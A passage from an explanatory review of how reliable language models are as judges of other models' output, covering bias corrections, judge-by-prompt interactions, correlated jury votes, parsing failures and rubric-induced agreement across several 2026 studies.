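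All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If annotators pass a tenth of system X's bad answers, the corrected score will be about 3 points too high, however many answers they label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust for this, but the team has to know the annotators' error rates, and the annotators' mistakes have to be independent of the judge's, given the true label. The second condition fails if the annotators and the judge miss the same plausible errors in the answers.

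The labelled answers also have to be representative of the answers being scored. If a team asks people to check only the answers the judge marked as failing, every disagreement they find will be a good answer that the judge rejected, and PPI can only raise the score. A sample of last year's users, or of easy questions, can bias the correction in ways that are harder to notice. Choosing labels adaptively is another problem, as when a leaderboard uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area assumes a fixed sampling scheme, and develops a method for the adaptive case.

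A correction applies only to the combination of judge, prompt and parser on which it was measured. If the team changes any of these, it has to measure the errors again, and a hosted judge may change without the team's knowledge. As Fiedler points out, the team can reuse the human labels by running the new combination on the same labelled answers. But if it also used those answers to choose the prompt, the measured error rates will probably be too low. Arawjo finds that evaluation tools rarely keep the labels for tuning a judge separate from those for checking it. The team usually needs new labels if it changes the model under evaluation. It also needs them if it uses the judge to pick the best of several answers, since this favours bad answers that the judge scores too highly.

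Correcting an average does not correct individual verdicts. Of 1,000 answers from system X, the judge passes about 633 good ones and 67 bad ones. The correction shows that about 667 answers deserved to pass, but it doesn't identify the 67 bad answers or the 33 good ones that the judge rejected. A "pass" is right 90% of the time for system X and 74% for system Y. This doesn't matter for a report that needs only the pass rate, but a filter that blocks harmful replies or a training process that rewards each answer separately still acts on the uncorrected verdicts.

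## Experiments that change the judge and the prompt together

If a prompt change affected every judge the same way, a team could measure the effect on one judge and apply it to the others. Researchers test this with a factorial design, in which they run every judge with every prompt on the same answers. Here are invented average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for a set of answers in Spanish.

| | English prompt | Spanish prompt | Average |
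|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Judge B | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Translating the prompt raises scores by 0.2 on average, but it lowers judge A's scores by 0.4 and raises judge B's by 0.8. When the prompt's effect depends on the judge like this, the prompt and the judge have an *interaction*. If their effects added up, judge A with the English prompt would average 3.8 + 3.5 − 3.6 = 3.7. It averages 4.0, so the interaction in that cell is 0.3. The other three cells are also 0.3 above or below what addition predicts.

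Analysis of variance turns each effect into a share of the variance in the individual scores, called eta squared:

$$\eta^2_f = \frac{SS_f}{SS_{\text{total}}},$$

where $SS_f$ is the sum of squared deviations that come from factor $f$. In the example, the average squared deviation is 0.2² = 0.04 for the judge, 0.1² = 0.01 for the prompt and 0.3² = 0.09 for the interaction. If the individual scores have a variance of 1.0, these are also the values of $\eta^2$, and the remaining 0.86 comes from differences between answers and from noise. Unlike the variance components of generalizability theory, these shares describe only the judges and prompts in the experiment.

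### Nine prompting strategies in 27 languages

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. Its four open-weight judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, and the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. They gave about 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5 to translations, summaries, answers to questions and maths solutions. The 27 languages ranged from English to Yoruba and Tigrinya, for which models have far less training text.

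All nine prompting strategies used the same rubric for each task. The simplest contained only the instructions and the rubric. Others added example answers with scores, assigned the judge a professional role, or asked for step-by-step reasoning. One translated the whole prompt into the language of the answer, and another had the judge translate the answer into English before scoring it. Most of the answers were human-written references, which deserve high scores, so differences in score come mainly from the judge and the prompt.

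| Task | Judge | Strategy | Judge × strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (references only) | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.114 |
| Summaries | 0.438 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Questions | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.247 |
| Maths | 0.222 | 0.036 | 0.297 |
| All tasks | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.056 |

In every row, the interaction is larger than the effect of strategy alone. These shares would probably be smaller in an ordinary evaluation, where the answers differ more in quality and account for more of the variance.

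Translating the prompt produced the clearest change of sign between judges. Compared with the plain English prompt, the translated prompt raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 but lowered Aya's by 0.32 and those of the two Qwen judges by 0.20 and 0.10. Averaged over the four judges, scores rose by 0.05, so a reader who saw only that average would conclude that translation hardly matters. The effect also varied by language. Aya's scores rose by 0.22 in Spanish but fell by 2.16 in Yoruba.

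Gemma's result needs caution because its scores with the plain prompt were unusually low. Its average score for reference answers to questions was 2.29, while averages on that task were mostly above 4.5. With the other strategies, its scores were similar to the other judges', so almost any change of prompt would have looked like an improvement. One unusual pairing of judge and prompt can also create a large interaction. If four judges gave identical averages in every pairing except one, the interaction would be three times the strategy effect. The reported ratio is 2.9 for summaries, 4.2 for questions and 8.3 for maths. Much of the interaction could therefore come from a single bad pairing, which would be weaker evidence that every judge needs its own strategy.

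The translated prompts also differed in more than language. The Catalan version in the appendix calls the judge an expert and omits the instruction to score each criterion. Native speakers checked the translations for only some of the languages. Poor translation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers used verified templates for Spanish and Persian, and the judges still moved in opposite directions.

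Comparison with human ratings gives firmer evidence, since it doesn't depend on Gemma's low baseline. People had rated about 12,600 machine translations involving 11 African languages. With translated prompts, Gemma's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.455, its highest for any strategy, while Aya's correlated at 0.219, its lowest. With a prompt that assigned the role of professional translator, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.423 for Gemma and 0.404 for Aya. A team that chose the translated prompt because it worked best on Gemma, then switched to Aya, would get about half the correlation it expected.

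Some advice applied to all four judges. Each had lower correlations when told to translate the answer into English first than when given the professional role.

### A rubric that reverses the order of two judges

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, AI systems that search for information over many steps and then write a report with citations. They took records of this work and used a language model to insert one specific error into each, such as swapping two citation numbers. Two annotators checked every altered version. This produced 472 pairs of original and altered records. A judge succeeded on a pair if it gave the original a higher score, and ties counted as failures.

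No judge did well in the main comparison of 14 models. The best results were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools and 47.5% for errors in the final report. Wang and colleagues then gave four of the judges different protocols. The table shows how often two of them detected an error when they scored only the altered passage of a report.

| | One overall score | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
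| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 56.9% |

In this real example, Qwen3-32B leads by 14 points without the rubric and trails by 11 with it. Reversals like this make it unsafe to test the judge and the prompt separately.

The effect of the rubric also depended on the task. The next table gives the change in detection, in percentage points, when the judge used the rubric instead of giving one overall score.

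| Judge | Whole reasoning record | One reasoning step | Whole report | One passage of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.9 | −5.7 | +4.0 | +8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | −12.9 | +25.0 | +7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +14.2 | −0.7 | +6.0 | +20.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.9 | −0.3 | +20.0 | +33.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a rubric helps most when the judge is strong enough to apply it. The results for single passages and single steps fit this conclusion, but on whole reports Qwen3-32B gained four times as much as GPT-5.4.

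Part of the gain may come from finer scoring rather than from the criteria. Without the rubric, the judge gave one score from 1 to 10. With it, the score was the average of several ratings from 1 to 5. Four ratings can produce 17 different averages, which makes ties less likely, and every tie counted as a failure. To isolate the effect of the criteria, the researchers would have had to use the same scale with and without the rubric.

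Granularity had a more consistent effect. Scoring only the altered step or passage, instead of the whole record or report, improved detection in all 16 comparisons, by 3 to 34 points. But this protocol gave the judge the part already known to contain the error. In normal use nobody knows where the error is, so the judge would have to score every step or passage and might mark down sound ones. Some errors, such as a report drifting off topic, were also easier to detect in the whole document.

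Asking the judge to reason before scoring made the rubric more helpful, mainly when stronger judges graded final reports. The results were mixed when judges graded reasoning records.

### Replacing the judge while the prompt stays the same

Yang and colleagues tested the common assumption that a newer or larger model will be a better judge, using eight judges and one main prompt. Four judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. The study also included two strong models from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for reference.

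The judges labelled 419 deliberately tricky comparisons from LLMBar, 894 general ones from PandaLM and 1,997 from Chatbot Arena. They also used a three-level scale to grade 200 answers from Judge's Verdict, a set of technical questions.

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
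| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

On two of the four datasets, a model almost twenty times larger did no better. Yang and colleagues also ran 18 McNemar's tests, one for each step from one model to the next on each of the three sets of comparisons. McNemar's test considers only the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was significant, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, it raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%.

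Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of those differences was significant even before the correction. The tests could have missed improvements of a point or two, so the releases may not be equally good, but the results show that a team can't count on a new release to improve its judge.

Better judges were still sensitive to the order of the answers, but less so. On LLMBar, swapping the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The newest release, M2.7, was at the top of that range. Bias towards answers padded with harmless extra text also fell, from 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B to about 13% for MiniMax.

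Accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when only one answer is correct, a judge whose verdict flips must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge with 90% accuracy averaged over both orders can therefore flip on at most 20% of items, while a judge with 60% accuracy can flip on up to 80%.

Yang and colleagues used one main prompt, so their study can't show whether the upgrades would have the same effect with another. They also tried a few other prompts on LLMBar, where the order of the model families stayed the same and stronger judges were more stable. But *JudgeSense*, a 2026 study of 13 judges cited by Mehrabi and colleagues, found that a model's size did not predict how stable its verdicts were when the prompt was reworded.

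### Juries that repeat their mistakes

Yang and colleagues' study also explains why the majority votes described earlier barely helped. Repeated votes by one judge on the same item tend to be all right or all wrong. If the votes were independent, the majority of five votes from a judge that is right 70% of the time would be right 84% of the time. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if all votes on an item are the same. On LLMBar, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

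The beta-binomial model predicts how well a jury does when its votes are correlated. It gives each item its own probability $q$ that a single vote is right. This probability varies between items according to a beta distribution whose mean is the judge's overall accuracy, $p$:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \alpha = ps, \qquad \beta = (1-p)s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

If $\rho$ is close to 0, $s$ is large and $q$ is close to $p$ for every item, so the votes are almost independent. If $\rho$ is close to 1, $s$ is small and $q$ is close to either 0 or 1. The judge then gets some items right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, and extra votes add little. For an odd number of votes $K$, the probability that the majority is right is

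$$\sum_{k=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{k}\,\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;K-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For a judge with 70% accuracy and a jury of five votes, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation between votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% |
| 0.20 | 76.5% |
| 0.70 | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

At the correlations Yang and colleagues measured, five votes cost five times as much as one and add almost no benefit. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically wrong by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while the corrected predictions were typically wrong by 0.8 and 0.4 points. The corrected predictions look slightly more accurate than they should, because the researchers estimated $\rho$ from the same votes whose majority they then predicted.

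Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the jurors' errors were independent. All the jurors received the same prompt, which may have caused them to make the same mistakes. Giving each juror a different prompt would test that explanation, but the study did not include such a jury.

### Replies that the parser can't read

The study's largest gains came from debate, in which two judges exchanged arguments for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% in the first round to 89.7% at the end, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. When both judges were strong or came from the same family, debate added 0.5 to 5.0 points.

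As described earlier, the code recorded a vote for answer A when it couldn't read a first-round reply, but kept the judge's previous verdict when it couldn't read a later one. If A is correct half the time, the first-round default is right half the time. If the readable first-round replies were also as accurate as the final verdicts, about 61% of first-round replies would have to be unreadable for the default to explain the whole rise from 65.4% to 89.7%. That would be a very high failure rate, but without logs nobody can rule it out or calculate how much of the rise a lower rate would explain.

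Leaving out unreadable replies also causes problems. Mehrabi and colleagues excluded them from the averages, so two prompts may be scored on slightly different sets of answers. Yang and colleagues ran their significance tests only on items where both judges' replies were readable, which makes the comparison fair but hides how often each judge gives an unreadable reply. They recommend reporting the share of readable replies and the fallback rule, and keeping the raw replies so that others can check the effect.

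Failures can depend on the combination of model and format. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, report an extreme case from a task other than judging, in which models extracted facts from Chinese documents. When Mistral-7B had Chinese instructions and had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, only 192 of its 1,701 extracted facts (11%) were usable, partly because the model kept writing after it should have stopped. Making it stop at a set marker raised the usable share to 45%. A judge that fails this often with one format could seem incompetent when it only needs a different one.

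It is less clear whether parsing failures also bias the remaining scores. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between judges' parsing failures and systematic bias, but with only 15 combinations of settings, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

### Rankings that survive unreliable verdicts

Changing the judge or the prompt does not always change the conclusion. Lu and colleagues had three small judges (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) score 2,000 German-to-English translations by 16 systems, and varied the rubric, the output format and the language of the prompt. They used the official human scores for the same systems as the standard.

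Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, measured how closely each judge's ranking matched the human ranking. It ranged from 0.683 to 0.717 across the three judges. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so each judge put between 101 and 103 pairs in the same order as the human ranking. Changing the judge therefore made almost no difference to the level of agreement, although the judges may have misplaced different pairs.

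Verdicts on individual pairs of translations were far less reliable. Kappa was 0.05 to 0.06, and swapping the order of the two translations changed 47% to 63% of verdicts.

Both results can be true because averaging removes random errors. Suppose a judge prefers the better system's translation 55% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, the better system wins a majority about 87% of the time over 125 translations and more than 99% over 1,000. Averaging doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference for one system's style.

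Whether a ranking changes also depends on how far apart the systems' scores are. Lu and colleagues prove that two systems can't swap ranks if the gap between their scores is larger than the sum of the shifts in those scores. For example, if system X leads by 0.30 and a new prompt moves X's score by 0.10 and Y's by 0.15, X must still be ahead. If X leads by only 0.20, the order may reverse.

For each judge, 13 to 15 of the 120 pairs were near-ties with an unstable order. Combining the three judges reduced this to 9, but the combined ranking had a tau of 0.700, no better than a typical single judge. BLEU, a simple formula from 2002 that counts matching words and phrases, had a tau of 0.683 in the same audit. The stable rankings are therefore weak evidence of how well these judges understand translation.

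Changing the protocol affected the results about as much as changing the judge. On the audit's standardised score scale, a new judge moved the results by 0.055, a new rubric by 0.067 and a new output format by 0.047. Shifts this small should not change the rankings on a leaderboard where the systems are clearly separated.

### Combinations that nobody has run

*LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) groups the sources of variation in a judge's output under five headings: the design of the measure, the prompt and its context, the model's preferences, the extraction of the answer, and the version and aggregation of models. Crossing even a few settings from each group requires many verdicts. Three judges, three wordings, two rubrics, two answer orders, two output formats and three repeated calls produce 216 verdicts per item, or 108,000 for 500 items.

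None of these experiments comes close to that. Mehrabi and colleagues crossed judges with strategies but kept one rubric for each task. Wang and colleagues crossed judges with rubrics but changed the scale at the same time. Yang and colleagues varied the judge, the answer order and the number of votes, mostly with one prompt. These experiments can therefore miss interactions between three or more settings, such as a rubric that helps one judge only when the answers are in a certain order.

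Missing combinations can also distort a comparison between prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning gave the most consistent scores across languages, with an average variation of 0.036, against 0.103 to 0.165 for the other strategies. But they never used it for translation, where scores varied most. For summaries alone, the average variation was 0.021 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.025 for prompts with scored examples, so most of the apparent advantage comes from leaving out translation.

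Experiments also need to test both single scores and pairwise comparisons with each judge. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect small changes in which values a chatbot emphasised when it discussed climate policy. Single scores barely registered the changes ($R^2$ below 0.03), so the researchers used pairwise comparisons with three judges for each. Their main results combine the three judges' verdicts and don't show whether each judge could detect the changes.

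When many combinations are possible, researchers can also choose one that gives a convenient result. Camuffo and colleagues warn that model verdicts are now cheap enough for a researcher to try prompts until one supports the hypothesis. They recommend registering the procedure in advance.

Before choosing a judge, a team with a limited budget can still try each candidate with several prompts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a team that tested only the overall score would have rejected Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest detection rate of the four judges when it used the rubric.

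## Evidence that the procedure itself can produce agreement

A new rubric can change both how judges score and how closely they agree. Many teams have no human labels and treat agreement between judges as the main sign that the scores are sound. But two teachers who both deduct a mark for every spelling mistake will give nearly the same marks even if they disagree about which essays are good. *Protocol-induced agreement* is agreement that comes from a shared feature of the procedure, such as a rubric, tie rule or answer format, and not from raters seeing the same quality.

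A simple model shows why the amount of agreement can't reveal its source. Suppose judge $j$ gives an answer the score

$$X_j = Q + S + E_j,$$

where $Q$ is the answer's quality, $S$ is anything else that all the judges respond to, and $E_j$ is the judge's own error. If the three are uncorrelated, the correlation between two judges is

$$r_{JJ} = \frac{\sigma^2_Q + \sigma^2_S}{\sigma^2_Q + \sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_E}.$$

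The correlation between two sets of scores is 0.70 whether quality accounts for 70% of the variance and $S$ for none, or quality accounts for 20% and $S$ for 50%. But the correlation between a judge's scores and quality is 0.84 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

$S$ can come from the protocol, as with the spelling rule, or from preferences that the models share, perhaps because they were trained on similar data. Replacing a judge won't remove an effect of the rubric, and a shared preference may remain even after the rubric is rewritten.

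### Judges that write their own rubrics

If a shared rubric produces much of the agreement between judges, agreement should fall when each judge writes its own rubric. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, using Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges. The judges scored answers to 100 writing tasks, ranging from fiction to patent documents.

In the main condition, each judge wrote down what it knew about the type of writing and which biases might affect it. It then wrote a rubric with five dimensions, such as "Atmospheric Dread Construction" for a Gothic horror story, and scored the answer. In a second condition, the judges had to use the same five dimension names (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria for each. In two further conditions, they shared the whole rubric. The table shows the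 average correlation between judges for answers from two models.

| Rubric | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge writes its own | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Shared dimension names, own criteria | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Full rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Fixed rubrics, reused throughout | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Sharing five words more than doubled the correlation, and also sharing the criteria barely changed it. The third row covers only Gemini and GPT, for which the full rubric changed the correlation from 0.59 to 0.61 on one model's answers and from 0.68 to 0.65 on the other's.

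Song and colleagues calculate that rubric structure accounts for 62% of agreement, because the correlation, averaged over the two models, rose from 0.24 to 0.62, and the increase is about 62% of the final value. They conclude that most of the agreement between judges in the published literature is an artifact of shared instruments. That conclusion goes far beyond their evidence, which comes from three judges, two models' answers and one way of writing rubrics.

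The starting figure of 0.24 is also in doubt. Elsewhere, the paper reports correlations of 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.53 for Qwen3-235B using the same method, with each judge writing its own rubric. With those as the baseline, shared names would account for about 23% of the final correlation instead of 62%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Sampling temperature probably isn't the cause, because the average correlation stayed between 0.38 and 0.52 at the three temperatures with listed results.

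One possible explanation is that the two calculations use different units. Song and colleagues sometimes correlate each answer's average score over five criteria and sometimes its scores on single criteria, but they don't say which they used in the rubric experiment. Averaging reduces noise, which raises the correlation. If scores on different criteria within one judge's rubric correlate at about 0.4, a between-judge correlation of 0.22 for single criteria becomes 0.43 for averages, which matches the two figures for DeepSeek-R1.

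If this explanation is right, the low figures also come from comparing scores on different criteria. When judges write their own rubrics, Claude's first criterion may be about atmosphere and Gemini's about grammar, so there is little reason for those scores to match. Shared names make it possible to compare scores on the same criterion. Reporting both calculations for every condition would show whether the explanation is correct.

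Even if the figures are right, a fall in agreement doesn't show that the earlier agreement was meaningless, because judges with different rubrics may be measuring different things. If one teacher marks grammar and another marks originality, their marks will differ even if both mark well. For the same reason, generalizability theory treats only variation between rewordings of the same rubric as measurement error. Shared dimension names specify which properties to score, so any good set of instructions should produce some of the added agreement.

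The study had no human labels, so it could not show which set of scores was better. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that domain knowledge breaks up an "illusion" of agreement. Their leading example is a pitch to investors in a Chinese education company. With the ordinary rubric, Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. When the judges wrote their own rubrics, Gemini stayed at 9.9, Claude dropped to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7.

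According to the paper, the judges at first missed China's 2021 ban on for-profit school tutoring, which would put the company out of business. But comments from Claude and GPT in the appendix describe a company that offers vocational education and criticize the pitch for ignoring the ban. It is therefore unclear whether the ban applied to the company and how wrong the high scores were.

### Near-perfect agreement on rankings

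Song and colleagues also had the judges score answers from 32 models with a shared rubric. The judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.99 on average, but their scores for individual answers from the same model correlated at only 0.72. The paper calls this gap the "Resolution Paradox", but averaging alone can produce it, as with the translation rankings described earlier.

Rankings of very unequal models are almost no evidence of how well judges agree on individual answers. Suppose the models' true average scores have a variance of 2, the scores for any one model's answers also have a variance of 2, and each judge scores 100 answers per model. If two judges' scores for one model's answers correlate at 0.72, their average scores for the models correlate at 0.997. If their scores for one model's answers correlated at only 0.20, the averages would still correlate at 0.992. The 32 models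 were very unequal, with average scores from 1.2 to 7.8.

For training, which rewards each answer separately, a correlation of 0.99 between rankings doesn't show that another judge would assign similar rewards.

Agreement was also lower on answers from better models, averaging 0.76 for reasoning models and 0.81 for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that judges fall back on superficial features when the writing is good. Range restriction is another possible cause, since good answers may differ less from each other. But agreement was lowest, at 0.595, for the worst of the 32 models, apparently because the judges penalised incoherent text to different degrees.

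### Clearer rubrics and agreement with people

Disagreement between judges can show where a rubric is ambiguous. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether rewriting the ambiguous parts makes judges agree more with each other, and whether it also makes them agree more with people. The panel of judges had three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into clauses, and the judges applied each clause to a small set of practice items. The editor, which saw no human labels, then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most.

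Any rewriting might raise agreement, for instance because the editor adds examples. As a control, Han and Kim therefore had the same editor rewrite an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random. They settled on their hypotheses and tests before running the evaluation.

The study used three datasets with human labels: SummEval, the set of rated summaries described earlier; HealthBench, where physicians decided whether replies to medical questions met criteria; and USR, a set of rated dialogue replies. The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed clauses, with 95% intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges. The measure of agreement with people is Kendall's tau for SummEval, a rank correlation for USR, and macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each verdict.

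| Dataset | Between judges, against original rubric | Between judges, against control | With people, against original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

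On SummEval, the judges agreed more with each other but not detectably more with the experts. In the control, random edits left alpha at 0.572, close to the original 0.577, which rules out a general effect of rewriting. The editor and three of the judges were Claude models, but a bias toward Claude's reading of the clauses is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because weighted kappa also rose from 0.58 to 0.65 among the three small judges from different companies.

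The other two datasets showed no clear effect. The gain on USR was below the 0.05 minimum that Han and Kim had set, and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Human agreement fell on HealthBench, but that change was not significant after correction either. HealthBench was a weak test because the editor changed only 5 of its 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to only 15% of the items.

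Judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people, because the editor of a rubric has to choose between readings of it. Suppose a rubric asks for "relevant" summaries, and the judges split over whether background information counts as relevant. If the editor writes that it doesn't, the judges will agree more with each other, but they will move away from the human annotators if the annotators thought it did. The editor can't tell from the judges' disagreement which reading the annotators had in mind.

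The result for human agreement is less informative than it looks, though. Han and Kim compared the experts with the average of all five judges, and this average was already quite reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters as

$$\frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r},$$

where $r$ is the reliability of one rater. Using alpha for $r$, the reliability of the five-judge average rose only from 0.87 to 0.90. Even if all the added agreement had been about quality, tau would have risen by only about 0.01, and the interval of −0.037 to 0.021 allows for that. The study makes a large gain in human agreement unlikely, but it can't show that the new consensus was worthless. Han and Kim caution that they ran no test for equivalence.

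The comparison with the control is more suggestive. On all three datasets, judges agreed less with people after edits to disputed clauses than after random edits, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. All three intervals include zero, though SummEval's barely does. A team that chose its rubric by agreement between judges would have picked the version that agreed slightly less with people.

Han and Kim also found a case in which two judges agreed on a wrong verdict, possibly because of the rubric's wording. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user follow-up questions. Given a reply that was only a follow-up question, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. The negative wording probably caused Haiku's error, since its explanation was right, and may have caused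 Luna's too.

### Ties that count as agreement

Changing how agreement is calculated can raise it even when the verdicts stay the same. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B compare pairs of AI-written job interviews and either pick the one less likely to be AI-written or call a tie. In one of six sets of comparisons, the two judges gave the same verdict 30.5% of the time. When a tie from either judge counted as agreeing with any verdict, the figure rose to 86.5%.

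Each set had 100 pairs of interviews, and the judges saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 200 comparisons. The judges gave the same verdict in 61 comparisons and picked opposite winners in 27. In the other 112, one judge called a tie and the other named a winner. The looser rule counted all 112 as agreements instead of disagreements.

De Baer and colleagues say the looser rule allows for uncertainty, and they report both figures. A tie against a win is arguably a smaller disagreement than two opposite wins, but under the looser rule a judge that always calls a tie agrees perfectly with every other judge. Across all six sets, GPT-4o called a tie 32% of the time and Llama 17%. Two judges that called ties at those rates and otherwise picked winners at random would agree 34% of the time under the strict rule and 72% under the looser one.

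The comparison of 21 judges showed that leaving ties out also raises agreement. A weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha is a better way to give partial credit, because both also correct for chance.

### Raters who see the judge's verdict

People can also agree with a judge because they have seen its verdict. In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score small models' answers to questions about photographs of factory products, such as whether a bottle was cracked. To validate GPT-5, they gave five people 370 of these answers. The raters saw the correct answer, the small model's answer, and GPT-5's score from 1 to 5 with its explanation. They then marked whether they agreed with the score, which they did 93.8% of the time.

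A rater in this position may start from the judge's score and look for reasons to accept it, which psychologists call anchoring. The form also makes it easy for raters to agree even if they aren't swayed. A rater who would have given a 3 may decide that a 4 with a sensible explanation is fair. The 93.8% is therefore an endorsement rate and isn't directly comparable to the agreement between a judge and people who score independently.

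Arunan and colleagues acknowledge that blind scoring limits anchoring, but they decided against it because they thought assigning five separate scores to each answer would be too tiring. They instead recruited raters who had not helped write the correct answers. This protects against raters' attachment to those answers but not against the influence of GPT-5's score. They ran no blind comparison, so the size of that influence is unknown.

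A smaller check would have been enough to estimate how much GPT-5's verdict influenced the raters. They could have given only an overall score to 100 answers before seeing the verdict. Researchers can also deliberately change some scores by a point or two before showing them to raters. If raters endorse most of the changed scores too, a high endorsement rate is weak evidence for the judge.

### Preferences that models share

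Judges may also agree because the models have similar preferences. Detecting this takes three figures from the same items: agreement between judges, between people, and between judges and people. If judges and people respond only to quality and their errors are independent, the three correlations should satisfy

$$r_{JH} = \sqrt{r_{JJ}\, r_{HH}},$$

where $J$ stands for a judge and $H$ for a person. This is the correction for unreliable measurements that Charles Spearman published in 1904. If $r_{JH}$ is lower than the right-hand side, the judges share something that people don't, or people share something that the judges don't.

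*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all three figures for 1,182 questions and answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges rated each answer. The last column of the table is $r_{JH}$ divided by the value the formula predicts.

| Rubric | Between judges | Between people | Judge and person | Share of predicted value |
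|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 67% |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 83% |

On the first two rubrics, judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this gap, because the formula already allows for it. The gap was smaller for task quality, which depends on constraints that a rater can check. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that agreement between judges is more trustworthy when the answer is verifiable, but this conclusion is based on only one verifiable rubric. The label "subjective" also fits hallucinations poorly, since a rater can often check whether an answer invents facts.

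Their best-known figures come from a second dataset of medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When judges chose between two answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. This dataset has no figure for agreement between people, because it merges the labels of 15 annotators without recording who gave which. If kappa behaved like a correlation, unreliable human labels could explain the whole gap between 0.445 and 0.128 only with a reliability below 0.04, which would make them close to random.

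Mukherjee and colleagues treat each rater's scores as a direction in space and convert correlations into angles, where 0° means perfect correlation and 90° means none. They then test whether averaging several judges' scores brings the result closer to people's scores. Like He and colleagues, they hold out one person and compare both that person and the judges with the average of the other two people.

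They report that no number of judges would match the held-out person on linguistic acceptability or hallucinations. Converting the angles back to correlations shows how close the judges come.

| Rubric | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
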